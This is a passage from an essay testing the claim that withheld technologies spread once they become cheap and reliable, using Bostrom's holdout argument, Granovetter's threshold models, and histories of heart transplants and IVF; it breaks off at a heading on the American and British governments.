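# Do withheld technologies spread once they become cheap and reliable?

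## The claim that restraint ends when a technology becomes cheap and reliable

A withheld technology is one that a capable actor declines to develop, use or release, at least partly for ethical or safety reasons. The actor may be a state, a profession, a company or a laboratory. Its restraint may rest on a law, a professional norm, an agreement with others or simply its own choice. Technologies that have been withheld at some time include heart transplants, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb), human cloning, the selection and editing of embryos, nuclear weapons, schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, search engines for faces and some AI models.

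One view is that restraint ends once a technology becomes cheap and reliable. On this view, those who refuse a technology give up little while it is expensive and often fails. As the price falls and attempts begin to succeed, someone adopts it and others copy them. Eventually the richer countries or companies that had refused join in, because they have begun to lose something by refusing. Several writers dispute that any technology is inevitable in this way, but the view can be checked against history once its terms are defined.

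### The claim as a conditional

The claim is that if a withheld technology becomes cheaper to use and reliable enough that success is likely, it spreads fast and richer holdouts follow. Reliability is the chance that an attempt succeeds without serious harm to the user or the person treated. The first mover is the first actor to use or release what others withhold. A holdout is an actor that could adopt the technology but still refuses after others have begun, and a richer actor is one with more money than the first mover and usually more to lose. The technology is supposed to spread through a cascade of imitation, in which each adoption makes the next more likely.

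The claim applies only once a technology is cheap and reliable, so continued restraint over one that is still expensive or unreliable is not evidence against it. It would count against the claim if capable actors still left a technology alone after it became cheap and reliable, or if a few actors adopted one while richer actors kept refusing. If a technology began to spread while it was still expensive and dangerous, that would not contradict the claim, but it would suggest that price and reliability were never what held people back.

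"Fast" needs to mean within a stated number of years, since otherwise a defender of the claim can always reply that an unused technology will spread later. "Cheap and reliable" has to be defined by prices and failure rates, measured separately from uptake, because the claim becomes a tautology if we infer from a technology's spread that it must have become cheap enough.

### Bostrom's passage on holdouts

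The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this claim most clearly in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is mostly about machine intelligence, but its second chapter considers other routes to greater intelligence, including genetic selection. Parents would make several embryos by IVF and implant the one whose genes predict the most favoured traits. Bostrom expects adoption to start slowly, because some countries might ban the practice on moral or religious grounds and many couples would prefer to conceive in the usual way. Germany avoids anything that resembles enhancement because of its history with eugenics, while China or Singapore, which have long-term population policies, might promote it.

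Once somebody has set the example and results begin to appear, Bostrom writes, "holdouts will have strong incentives to follow suit". Nations that abstain would risk becoming "cognitive backwaters" and losing economic, scientific, military and prestige contests to nations that adopt the technology. Parents would see selected children win places at elite schools and want the same advantage for their own. Attitudes might change greatly within about a decade of proof that the technology works and brings a large gain.

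Bostrom's wording is more careful than the popular version of the idea. He says that holdouts will have incentives, which they might resist, and gives the rapid change of attitude only "some chance". The trigger is demonstrated benefit, and his sentence about holdouts doesn't mention the procedure's price. He also doesn't say that the holdouts will be the richer countries, although his example of Germany suggests it. The full claim, that richer actors will give up restraint if the cost falls, therefore goes somewhat beyond its best source.

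The benefits of selection would also take longer to demonstrate than those of a treatment whose success is visible at once, because the results that would impress a rival nation are clever adults. Bostrom allows five to ten years to gather the genetic information, ten to build up significant use, and another twenty to twenty-five for a selected generation to become productive.

Bostrom's evidence for a quick change in attitudes is American opinion on IVF. He reports that only 18% said they would use it to treat infertility in a poll taken "a few years" before the first IVF birth, that of Louise Brown in July 1978, and that 53% said so just afterwards. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, confirms the second figure. Gallup interviewed 2,684 adults on 4–7 August 1978 and found 53% willing to have the procedure if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, 36% unwilling, and 60% in favour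 of it generally. But Bostrom's source for the earlier figure is a Harris survey from 1969. Different firms therefore ran the two polls, nine years apart, and some of the change may have come before the birth. A poll from the spring of 1978 would help to show how much, but neither Bostrom nor Kiefer cites one.

Critics of human genetic engineering also dispute this history. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* recalls that Louise Brown's birth aroused wonder and hope from the start, and accuses some people of rewriting the story in response to public opposition to cloning and "designer babies". The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, which is more hopeful about new techniques, agrees that the hostile coverage of 1978 did not represent public opinion. If they are right, public opinion changed less than the story of a sudden conversion implies. In any case, a survey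 in one country is weak evidence of how a nation that has refused a technology will behave.

Bostrom remarks in passing that delay can come from fear of failure, which leads to demands for safety testing, or from fear of success, which leads to demands for regulation because people object to what the technology would do if it worked. This distinction matters more for the general claim than the polls do, because better reliability reduces only the fear of failure and may increase the fear of success. An endnote in the same chapter lists the secular objections to genetic selection: inequality, medical safety, an enhancement "rat race", the responsibilities of parents, the shadow of eugenics, human dignity and the limits of state involvement. A good success rate would remove only the objection about medical safety.

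### Two weaker claims

The conditional claim is easily confused with the claim that someone will eventually use the technology, which is much more likely to be true. A single user at any future date would make this second claim true, even if every other actor refused forever, in which case the conditional claim would be false.

The claim that restraint ends when a technology becomes cheap and reliable often rests on a more general one, which Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. He formulated it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and later took it up in *Superintelligence*. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it. Part of the argument is that, although researchers may neglect a line of work for decades, general advances in instruments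 and understanding keep making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough or another route leads to the same capability.

The proviso matters because a civilisation that collapsed or stopped doing research would not complete its technological development. Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could fail even if research continues. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any length of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. The conjecture is also only about having capabilities, and Bostrom adds that obtaining one does not imply "that it will be used at all". It includes no dates, imitation or richer actors, so someone can accept it and still reject the claim about restraint.

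*Superintelligence* introduces the conjecture to answer what Bostrom calls the futility objection, the argument that blocking research is pointless because somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom replies that even if every capability eventually arrives, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and policy can affect all of these. Restraint that delays a technology by twenty years is therefore still useful if people make use of that time.

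The same pages show how believing that restraint is futile could help a technology spread. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and does a larger harm to everyone. A fairly altruistic official who is sure that others will go ahead may decide that, since the harm is coming anyway, the country may as well take the benefit. If officials in several countries reason this way, they bring about the spread they expected. Forecasts of a bandwagon are therefore not quite neutral. Bostrom predicts that selection might become the thing responsible couples do. In *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, the political scientist Jennifer Denbow treats this prediction as a hope that social pressure will achieve what eugenicists once sought from the state. Bostrom's sentence is a forecast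 hedged with "might", but a reader could well take it as encouragement.

The other weak claim is that useful technologies spread. Most do, but examples such as tractors and telephones have little bearing on this question, because few people who could buy a telephone refused on principle. The relevant cases are those where somebody stood to gain from a technology and held back. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, defines its subject roughly as cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from pursuing a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This is narrower than restraint in general, since a hospital that stops performing an operation because its own patients are dying bears part of the downside itself.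 The definition also excludes technologies that nobody adopted because they were not worth having, which would be false examples of restraint.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) offered an explanation of why one adoption can make another more likely, and why the process runs to the end in one place and dies out in another. His explanation does not require anyone to change their mind about right and wrong. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of acting, as the person sees them, first outweigh the drawbacks.

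Granovetter's running example is a riot. Each person in a crowd of a hundred has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and those two are enough for the next, until all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot stops at one person because nobody will join a single rioter. A newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

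Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and s(t) the share that has joined by time t. Then s(t + 1) = F(s(t)), and the process stops where F(s) = s. The jumps also occur when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter also gave a hundred people thresholds that follow a bell curve centered on 25. When the spread is narrow, about six of them end up rioting, but once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, nearly all do.

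The paper gives the diffusion of innovations as an application of its model, using the example of Korean village women who wait to adopt birth control until enough neighbours have done so. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* records that Granovetter and Roland Soong later extended the model to the diffusion of technology. Several features of the model also apply to withheld technologies.

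Thresholds are different from moral beliefs. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or much want to, but who joined in because refusing would have lowered their standing with the rest. A government could likewise adopt a technology it still believes is wrong. Thresholds also depend on the situation and change with the costs and benefits of adopting, so they can change as a technology becomes cheaper and more reliable. People can respond only to adoptions they know about. If early users keep quiet, the number of users may already have passed many thresholds without anyone acting on it.

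Luck can play a large part in whether adoption spreads. Suppose that crowds of a hundred gather at random from a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. By Granovetter's arithmetic, 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain exactly one starter and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so the riot ends with one person. At most one person therefore riots in just over half of the crowds, although everyone would riot in a perfectly representative crowd. Often far fewer than a hundred states or companies are able to use a given technology, so one decade without adoption, or one rush to adopt, is weak evidence about how willing they are to adopt it.

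The model's thresholds explain nothing if nearly everyone would either act whatever others did or never act. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people in a street open their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, mostly in response to the rain. A fall in price can similarly lead many people to adopt a technology at about the same time, mostly in response to the price.

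### An illustration with ten actors

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how cost, reliability and imitation interact. Let actor i adopt a technology when

pB − (1 − p)L − C ≥ r_i − n

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success, L the loss on failure, C the cost of trying, r_i the actor's reluctance and n the number of earlier adopters. The left side is what the actor expects to gain. The right side is the reluctance that remains after others have gone ahead. Take ten actors with reluctance 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and set B = 10 and L = 5.

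| Conditions | Expected gain (left side) | Actors that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, C = 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| p = 0.6, C = 3 | 1 | 10 |
| p = 0.5, C = 1.5 | 1 | 10 |
| p = 0.2, C = 0 | −2 | 0 |
| p = 0.6, C = 3, but the actor with reluctance 2 has 3 instead | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.6, C = 3, but the first use raises everyone else's reluctance by 1 | 1 | 1 |

At even odds, the least reluctant actor needs an expected gain of 1 but faces a small expected loss, so no one adopts. At p = 0.6, the expected gain is exactly 1 and that actor adopts. The next actor's remaining reluctance then falls from 2 to 1, and the rest adopt in turn. The actors' thresholds are now 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the same pattern as Granovetter's first crowd on a smaller scale. Halving the cost at even odds has the same effect as this rise in reliability.

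A lower price cannot always make up for low reliability, however. With these values, the cascade starts when p is at least (6 + C)/15, which is 0.6 when C is 3 and 0.4 when the technology is free. Below 0.4, the risk of failure outweighs the expected gain even at a price of zero. At p = 0.2, someone would have to pay the first actor 3 to try it. A technology can therefore become very cheap and still go unused for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

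In the last two rows, one actor adopts and no one follows. In one row, a gap in the distribution of reluctance stops the process, as in Granovetter's altered crowd. In the other, the first use causes a backlash. Raising p to two-thirds overcomes both barriers, because the expected gain becomes 2 and all ten actors adopt. With a stronger backlash, raising p may not be enough. If the first use adds 7 to everyone else's reluctance, the next actor needs an expected gain of 8, but at a cost of 3 even certain success yields only 7.

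The example can also mimic Weber's umbrellas. If we remove n, so that no actor pays attention to the others, and set p = 1 and C = 0, the expected gain is 10 and all ten actors adopt without imitating each other. We cannot distinguish this from a cascade by counting adopters. The order and timing of adoption may help, and so may a record of what each actor knew and the reason it gave.

### Why richer actors might lag, and why they might follow

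The ten actors above all face the same costs and losses, but real actors differ. Granovetter expects "respectable citizens" to have high thresholds for rioting because they would lose more if arrested, and something similar applies to wealthy institutions. A large company or hospital is worth suing, and one scandal can damage the reputation it has built on other products or treatments. Rich states tend to have stricter laws and regulators with enough staff to enforce them. Rich actors may also have alternatives, such as another therapy or a powerful ally, so they gain less by adopting the withheld technology.

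In the illustration, a richer actor might lose 20 on failure instead of 5. At p = 0.6 and C = 3, it expects to lose 5, while the others expect to gain 1. Raising p to 0.9 improves its expected result by 9 and the others' by 4.5. Halving the cost improves everyone's by 1.5, which a rich actor will hardly notice. This casts some doubt on the claim that lower cost ends restraint among richer holdouts. An actor that could always afford a technology did not refuse it because of the price, and a lower price can lead it to adopt only indirectly, by increasing the number of users around it.

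Those other users can exert pressure in several ways. Bostrom stresses rivalry, where a state that was content to abstain while everyone abstained may reconsider when a competitor gains an advantage. Travel also adds pressure, because once citizens can buy a procedure abroad, a ban at home restrains mainly those who cannot afford the journey, and doctors at home still have to look after the patients who return. Early adopters also bear the failures and publish, or at least reveal, the results, so a holdout can see p rise without having risked anything. The same evidence can also show that the technology does not work, in which case waiting was the better choice.

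Some adopters also have more influence than others. In one of Granovetter's variations, a person will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has joined. So far 48 of 100 people have, but they include 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd, and the person counts friends double. The perceived share is therefore 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A rich state might similarly ignore a dozen small clinics in places it does not regard as peers but react at once to a single rival.

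Richer actors will sometimes move first. In Granovetter's other examples, teachers with tenure should be more willing to strike, and migrants with more economic and psychological resources tend to leave first. Wealth gives an actor more to lose but also makes a given loss easier to bear, and which effect is stronger will vary from one technology to another.

### What to ask of each case

The first question is who withheld the technology and why. A surgeon who fears killing the patient, a legislature that objects to the technology's purpose and a company that fears a lawsuit are all exercising restraint, but better results would affect their decisions very differently. For its case studies, AI Impacts asks researchers to record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. Recording the value given up helps researchers avoid crediting ethics when a technology was neglected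 because nobody much wanted it.

The next step is to establish how cost and reliability changed, and when. The figures have to date from before the technology spread. They should cover the whole cost of use, including the expense of defying any law against it. Harm to the person treated should count as a failure, even when the device or procedure did what its makers intended.

The first to adopt a withheld technology may have been rich or poor, a respected institution or an outsider, and may have acted openly or in secret. Their example may have reassured others or alarmed them into tightening the rules.

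The last question is who followed the first user, and how fast. One measure is the time from first use to general use. The claim about richer holdouts needs a second measure, the time from first use until a richer actor that had refused on ethical or safety grounds dropped its refusal. Bostrom's decade, which starts when a technology is proven to work, is a reasonable standard for both. Where a richer actor did change course, the record should show whether it was responding to other adopters or to the same fall in price and risk that had led them to adopt.

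## Heart transplants: copied at once, abandoned, then copied again when they worked

On 20 November 1967 the surgeon Norman Shumway announced that Stanford's hospital in California was ready to transplant a human heart. He and Richard Lower had first done the operation successfully in dogs in 1959, and most of their colleagues expected Shumway to be the first to do it in a human. According to Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment*, he was still waiting for a patient and a donor on 3 December, when Christiaan Barnard operated in Cape Town using Shumway's technique. Barnard's patient, a grocer named Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. On 6 December Adrian Kantrowitz, in Brooklyn, transplanted a heart into a baby, who died within seven hours. Barnard operated again on 2 January 1968. Shumway did his first human transplant on 6 January, and his patient, Mike Kasperak, lived for 15 days.

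### Imitation or release

A South African hospital went first, and two richer American ones followed within five weeks. Both American teams had decided to operate before they heard of Barnard, so their decisions were not imitation. The National Library of Medicine's *Replacing Hearts* describes how Kantrowitz had a recipient and a donor in the same hospital in May 1966 and gave up only because the donor's heart was too weak by the time it stopped. His next patient was already waiting in November 1967. Time magazine reported that December that teams at more than 20 centres had been ready, some for years, and were waiting for a suitable donor and recipient at the same time.

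Surgeons waited partly because of a moral and legal rule. American law defined death by the stopping of the heart, and a heart that has stopped soon deteriorates. *History of Heart Transplantation* (Stolf, 2017) reports that when James Hardy's team in Mississippi prepared for a human transplant in 1964, it decided not to switch off a donor's ventilator. A donor's heart would therefore have to stop on its own just when a recipient was failing. Hardy ended up using a chimpanzee's heart, which soon failed.

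The Houston surgeon Denton Cooley also recalls, in *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, that many surgeons wanted to begin but could not identify a donor. He credits Barnard with the courage to remove a beating heart. But Brink and Hassoulas (2009) report in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* that Barnard's team turned off the ventilator with the state's forensic pathologist in the room, and opened the donor's chest only after her heart had stopped and the pathologist had pronounced her dead.

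Barnard's example did make donors easier to find, which shortened Stanford's wait, but it didn't change anyone's mind there about whether to operate. Virginia White, whose heart went to Kasperak, had been fascinated by the news from Cape Town and told friends how marvellous it would be to give someone else a chance to live. When Shumway asked her husband for her heart, the family took half an hour to agree.

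Other teams did change their minds. In 1964 Stolf, then a medical student in São Paulo, and one other person proposed a human transplant to the surgeon Euryclides Zerbini, but the idea was judged premature. After Barnard's operation, Zerbini began preparing a team, and he performed a transplant on 26 May 1968.

### The wave of 1968

Surgeons did between 101 and 105 heart transplants in 1968, depending on the count. Stolf gives 102, in 52 centres and 17 countries. *Heart Transplants begin* (Buchstein, 2022) attributes the rush to Barnard's second patient, the dentist Philip Blaiberg, who went home from hospital and lived for 19 months. *Heart Transplant* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) counts 64 surgical teams in 24 countries by the end of 1970.

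Many of the new entrants were practised heart surgeons who had never transplanted anything, even in animals. The sewing was fairly easy. The hard part came afterwards, when doctors had to stop the patient's immune system from destroying the new heart without leaving the patient defenceless against infection. Washkansky's own doctors had mistaken pneumonia for rejection and increased the drugs that suppressed his immunity, which made the pneumonia worse. The worldwide counts that Brink and Hassoulas give work out at these survival rates:

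| Year of operation | Operations | Alive after one month | Alive after one year | Alive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102 | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| 1969 | 48 | 58% | 15% | 13% |
| 1970 | 16 | 63% | 25% | 19% |
| All three years | 166 | 55% | 18% | 11% |

Of those 166 patients, 23 were still alive at the end of 1970.

Heart transplants spread to dozens of hospitals within a year, while they were expensive and killed most of the people who received them. A cascade could therefore start without the technology being cheap or reliable. One reason is that patients with weeks to live risked only those weeks. Kasperak's widow said a year later that she did not think he would have had his last 15 days without the transplant. Surgeons also stood to gain prestige, particularly from performing the first transplant in their country. Only one team in each country could be first, which may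 partly explain why so few hospitals persisted.

A simple threshold model, in which each adopter brings the next one closer to joining, does not easily explain the fall in numbers. With heart transplants, each adopter also added to a public record of deaths. As that record grew, the annual number of operations fell from 102 to 48 and then 16, and Stolf puts it at 10 in 1971.

### A moratorium without a law

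As early as 1968, at a meeting of the American College of Cardiology in San Francisco, three eminent cardiologists asked for a pause of at least three months in heart transplants, Time reported. Asked whether he would observe it, Barnard replied, "No, I would not." The National Academy of Sciences accepted experimental transplants, but only by teams with enough experience and facilities. Senator Walter Mondale proposed a commission to study medical research, and Barnard told a Senate hearing that it would be an insult to American doctors.

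None of this stopped hospitals in 1968. They gave up one at a time as their own patients died. The Montreal Heart Institute did nine transplants in 1968, according to Transplant Québec's *First heart transplantation*, and suspended its programme in January 1969. Cooley recalls that his group in Houston did some 15 or 20, found that nobody lived beyond two years, and declared its own moratorium. Kantrowitz went back to mechanical devices. For much of this time, surgeons were asking each other whether a moratorium had already begun. Most teams had already stopped by the time a national body recommended one in 1970. Accounts differ on which body it was. Stanford Medicine names the American Heart Association, while Masarone and colleagues name the American Medical Association.

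The sociologist Renée Fox and her colleague Judith Swazey called this kind of pause a clinical moratorium. Doctors suspend the use of an experimental treatment on patients, usually because too many are dying, and may resume it later. Swazey and Fox introduced the idea in a 1970 study of an earlier operation, on the heart's mitral valve. Swazey, Watkins and Fox (1986) returned to it in *Assessing the Artificial Heart*, when surgeons began implanting mechanical hearts. Such a moratorium needs no law or enforcement, and it lasts only as long as doctors still have reasons for it.

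Abandonment also need not be universal. Four centres carried on through the 1970s: Cape Town, Stanford, Lower's group in Virginia and Christian Cabrol's in Paris. Barnard argued in 1970 that withdrawing would itself be "professionally unethical", because only further operations could solve the problem of rejection. He and Shumway also had better results than most. Four of Cape Town's first ten patients lived for more than 18 months, and 35% of Stanford's first 20 were alive after a year, about twice the world figure. The poor average results were therefore a good reason for a beginner to stop, but a weaker one for Stanford.

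Britain came closer to an official ban. Donald Ross's transplants in London in 1968 failed so publicly that kidney donations fell along with heart donations. According to *Follow Your Heart* (Park and English, 2023), the government's Chief Medical Officer declared a moratorium in 1973. Terence English, a newly appointed surgeon at Papworth Hospital near Cambridge, did not know this when he called a meeting that year to propose a transplant programme. He had just visited Stanford and recalls meeting patients there who seemed to be doing very well (Transplant and Life, *Sir Terence English*).

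The British state restricted heart transplants mainly by withholding money. Royal Papworth Hospital (2019) reports that in 1978 the Chief Medical Officer wrote to English that there would be no funds for a programme and that he did not want any "one-off" transplants. English found a local health authority willing to let him use Papworth's existing facilities for two patients. The first died after 17 days. The second, Keith Castle, received his heart in August 1979 and lived for more than five years. By March 1980, according to Hansard (1980), the government found recent results promising enough to justify developing the operation further.

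### How the operation became reliable

The first improvement was in detecting rejection. Doctors had relied mainly on electrocardiograms, which showed trouble only when the heart was already badly affected. In the early 1970s Philip Caves, a Scottish surgeon working at Stanford, began using a bioptome, small forceps that a doctor passes through a vein to snip tissue from the inside of the heart. Examining the tissue under a microscope shows whether immune cells are attacking the heart. Doctors could then raise the dose of anti-rejection drugs only when a patient needed it, so fewer patients died of infection. Stanford also became stricter in choosing patients because it had concluded that Kasperak had been too ill to survive any operation.

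The larger change was cyclosporine, a drug derived from a soil fungus. It acts mainly on T cells, the white blood cells that drive rejection, and leaves more of the body's other defences working than the older drugs, which suppressed immunity broadly. Stanford first used it in heart patients in 1980, and American regulators approved it in 1983. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival rose from below 50% to over 80%. West (1991) notes in *Organ Transplantation* that the drug was credited with turning heart transplants from an experimental treatment into an effective one.

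Cyclosporine cannot explain every return to heart transplants, however. English resumed in Britain before Stanford had tried the drug in hearts, and he quarrelled with the Cambridge surgeon Roy Calne, who wanted him to use it when its side effects were still largely unknown. Stanford's progress without the drug had persuaded English to resume. The few teams that ignored the moratorium had therefore produced much of the evidence that later ended it. If all 64 teams had stopped, cyclosporine would still have arrived, since kidney surgeons were testing it, but heart surgeons would have known much less about how to use it.

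### The second wave and who paid for it

Wallwork (1988), in *Heart and Lung Transplantation*, counted 5 active centres in the world in 1979. By 1987 there were 100 in the United States and probably more than 55 in Europe. Hospitals that had given up transplants started again. The Montreal Heart Institute resumed in 1983, according to the Canadian Medical Hall of Fame's *Diagnosis, Treatment and Prevention Heart & Vessels*, and Brazilian surgeons resumed in June 1984. Surgeons in Houston also resumed, which Cooley attributes to the new drug.

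The claim about restraint predicts this sequence, which took less than the decade the claim allows. Much of the spread looks like hospitals on several continents reacting separately to the same drug, but there are also signs of imitation. GAO's *Heart Transplants* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the number of American hospitals with programmes rose from 12 in 1983 to 131 in 1988. Yet 69 of the 131 did fewer than the recommended 12 transplants in 1988, and 22 did none. Donor hearts were scarce, with more than 900 patients waiting. Hospitals that opened programmes they could hardly use were probably responding to neighbouring hospitals as well as to the survival figures.

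The operation was still expensive. GAO put the average charge in 1987 at about $115,000, and private insurers paid most of it. Medicare, the public programme that insures older and disabled Americans, was slower to pay. *Coverage and Reimbursement for Heart Transplantation* (Evans, 1986) recounts that in 1980 the health secretary, Patricia Roberts Harris, said new technologies would have to pass a test of their "social consequences" before the government financed their wide distribution. Medicare then agreed to pay for a limited number of transplants at hospitals that supplied data on them, according to *The forgotten coverage with evidence* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2015). A ruling in April 1987 introduced general coverage. According to CMS, the agency that now runs Medicare, this coverage applied retroactively from 17 October 1986 at hospitals that met its criteria.

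Medicare therefore started paying for heart transplants after the second wave had begun. Evans had already surveyed the "proliferation" of transplant facilities in 1985. It seems that the operation first became reliable, and that this led insurers to cover it. Their payments then let hospitals offer an operation that few patients could have afforded. For the hospital and the patient, this had much the same effect as a fall in price.

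In Britain the order was similar. A charity paid for six patients after Castle's operation, and David Robinson, a Cambridge millionaire, gave £300,000 for 1981 and 1982. Meanwhile, the health department commissioned a three-year study of costs and benefits at Papworth and at Harefield, a hospital near London. The study found little doubt that transplants lengthened and improved patients' lives, and Park and English date adequate state funding to 1983. Britain, a rich country, had held out for about ten years after declaring its moratorium and had let private donors take the early risk.

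### What became of the ethical objections

The objection about the recipient was that surgeons were experimenting on the dying. Time wrote in 1967 that cutting out a living person's heart was tantamount to killing him, and that if the new heart failed, the surgeons would in effect have done so. In January 1968 The Harvard Crimson's *Specialists Question Transplant Surgery* quoted the Boston cardiologist Alexander Nadas as saying that the operations raised "immensely difficult ethical problems". Better survival answered most of this objection, because removing a patient's heart is easier to justify when four in five recipients are alive a year later.

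Better survival rates did not resolve the legal question of whether a brain-dead donor was dead. The local coroner threatened Shumway with a murder charge after his first transplant, though the district attorney refused to bring one. In 1972 a jury cleared Lower of wrongful death for taking the heart of a brain-dead donor. Defence lawyers in murder trials argued that the surgeon had killed the victim by removing the heart, and Shumway had to testify against that argument in Oakland in 1974. Doctors and lawmakers eventually changed the definition of death. A Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death in 1968, Britain's medical royal colleges accepted brainstem death in 1976, and California passed a law the same year. Historians still disagree about how much the demand for organs influenced the Harvard committee's work.

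The new definition also made the operation safer. Kantrowitz blamed some of his failures on having to wait until a donor's heart stopped, and English said that the 1976 ruling gave him the confidence to take a heart that was still beating. Removing an ethical and legal barrier therefore made transplants more reliable, whereas the claim about restraint depends on reliability weakening such barriers.

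Some objectors never changed their minds. David Evans, a cardiologist at Papworth, refused on moral and religious grounds to take part in heart transplants, and he spoke against them for the rest of his life. The hospital still built one of Europe's leading transplant programmes.

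## IVF: from refused funding to millions of births

In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, usually after giving her hormones that ripen several at once, and mix them with sperm in a dish. A few days later they place one or more embryos in her womb. The Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, who worked in Oldham, near Manchester, developed the procedure with Jean Purdy, a nurse and laboratory technician. In 1969 Edwards, Steptoe and a colleague published the first widely accepted evidence that human eggs could be fertilised outside the body. Steptoe could collect eggs with a laparoscope, a thin lighted tube inserted through the abdomen. By 1971 the team was growing embryos for several days.

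That February, Edwards and Steptoe applied for long-term support from the Medical Research Council (MRC), then the main British funder of medical research, but the council refused.

### What the MRC objected to

*Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), by Martin Johnson, Sarah Franklin and colleagues, reconstructs the decision from archives. The council refused funding on what the study calls ethical grounds, but most of the referees' objections were about safety or priorities.

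The referees feared that IVF embryos might be abnormal and grow into deformed babies, and they wanted experiments on other primates first. Some also worried about the women's safety. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that published a summary by the study's authors, notes that Edwards and Steptoe wanted to treat patients in a large house in Cambridge, away from hospital support.

The objection about priorities was that Britain already had too many births. *Why the MRC didn't fund research* (Medical Xpress, 2010) reports that all but one of the referees thought limiting fertility was much more important than relieving infertility, and that this was also government policy.

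Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo. The more important ethical question was whether IVF counted as treatment. Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, explains that gynaecologists hardly regarded infertility as a medical problem, so they saw attempts to relieve it as experiments on human beings. The Nazi experiments were a recent memory, and the book *Human Guinea Pigs* had just caused public disquiet about research on patients. Because referees gave infertility low priority, they saw almost no benefit to set against the risk and so applied a stricter safety standard.

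Some reasons had little to do with IVF itself. The two men had turned down places at the MRC's new research centre in London, and Cambridge had no academic department of obstetrics. They also talked to the press, which several referees thought improper.

The MRC's refusal was therefore only partly restraint, because the MRC saw little value in treating infertility and so, by its own estimate, gave up little by refusing to pay. It also withheld only money, while others stopped the work itself. The director of the national institute where Edwards worked until 1962 banned research on human IVF there. In New York in 1973, colleagues of the gynaecologist Landrum Shettles discovered that he was attempting IVF for a Florida couple and stopped him.

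### 112 transfers and two births

Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money in a cottage hospital near Oldham, a 12-hour round trip from Cambridge. For the years 1969 to 1978, Elder and Johnson counted at least 282 women who took part, 457 operations by Steptoe to collect eggs, and 112 attempted embryo transfers (*The Oldham Notebooks*, 2015). The transfers led to five clinical pregnancies and two live births: Louise Brown on 25 July 1978, and a boy the following January.

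For years the team gave women hormones to ripen several eggs, but the hormones seem to have made the womb less able to accept an embryo. Late in 1977 the team stopped using them and collected the one egg each woman would have released naturally. To time the operation, they tested her urine every three hours for the hormone surge that precedes ovulation. Both babies came from this method, according to Johnson's *A short history of IVF*.

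Nobody had met the referees' condition about primates by then. *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a review by the Ethics Advisory Board of the American health department (HEW), found that researchers had fertilised squirrel monkey eggs in a dish. But the successful primate transfers it described, in a baboon and a rhesus monkey, used embryos conceived naturally. Louise Brown therefore seems to have been the first healthy primate of any species born by IVF, so the evidence the MRC had wanted before any human trial came from the human trial itself.

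The MRC changed its policy in its annual report for 1978/79 and became a strong supporter of IVF research. The Progress Educational Trust's summary calls the evidence for this change "surprisingly thin", since only two of seven pregnancies had reached term. This fits the claim about richer holdouts well, because the MRC was a rich institution that withheld support for eight years and then changed its policy within about a year of the first success. However, it was responding to a result and had no rival funder to copy.

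### From Oldham to other countries

IVF spread slowly at first. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, Louise Brown's sister Natalie, born four years after her, was said to be the fortieth IVF child in the world. Surgeons had transplanted more than twice as many hearts in the first year after Barnard's first heart transplant. IVF was delayed partly because Steptoe had to leave Oldham when he reached retirement age, and neither the health service nor Cambridge University would support a new clinic. He and Edwards had to find private premises at Bourn Hall, near Cambridge.

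Meanwhile, Melbourne took the lead, and the third confirmed IVF baby was born there in June 1980. The press had reported a birth in Calcutta in 1978, but the doctors there had published no details. The Melbourne doctors started in the early 1970s, after Edwards' 1969 paper, and in 1973 they reported two very early pregnancies that did not continue. Like the American heart surgeons of 1967, they decided to try long before anyone had succeeded.

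The first American IVF birth was in December 1981, at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, run by Howard and Georgeanna Jones, who had helped Edwards obtain human eggs in 1965. France, West Germany and Sweden followed in 1982. Most of the early adopters were rich countries, and at least two of the teams had personal ties to Edwards. Poorer countries did not use IVF widely before richer ones did.

Success also led to new restrictions. The Australian state of Victoria asked the Melbourne doctors to stop using donated eggs while a committee considered the matter, but one team continued the work at a private hospital. In 1984 the state passed a law that limited IVF to married couples and restricted embryo research. Johnson attributes the law partly to the Catholic Church and feminist groups, which both opposed IVF, and partly to the doctors' combative manner. Some leading researchers left the state.

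### The American and British governments

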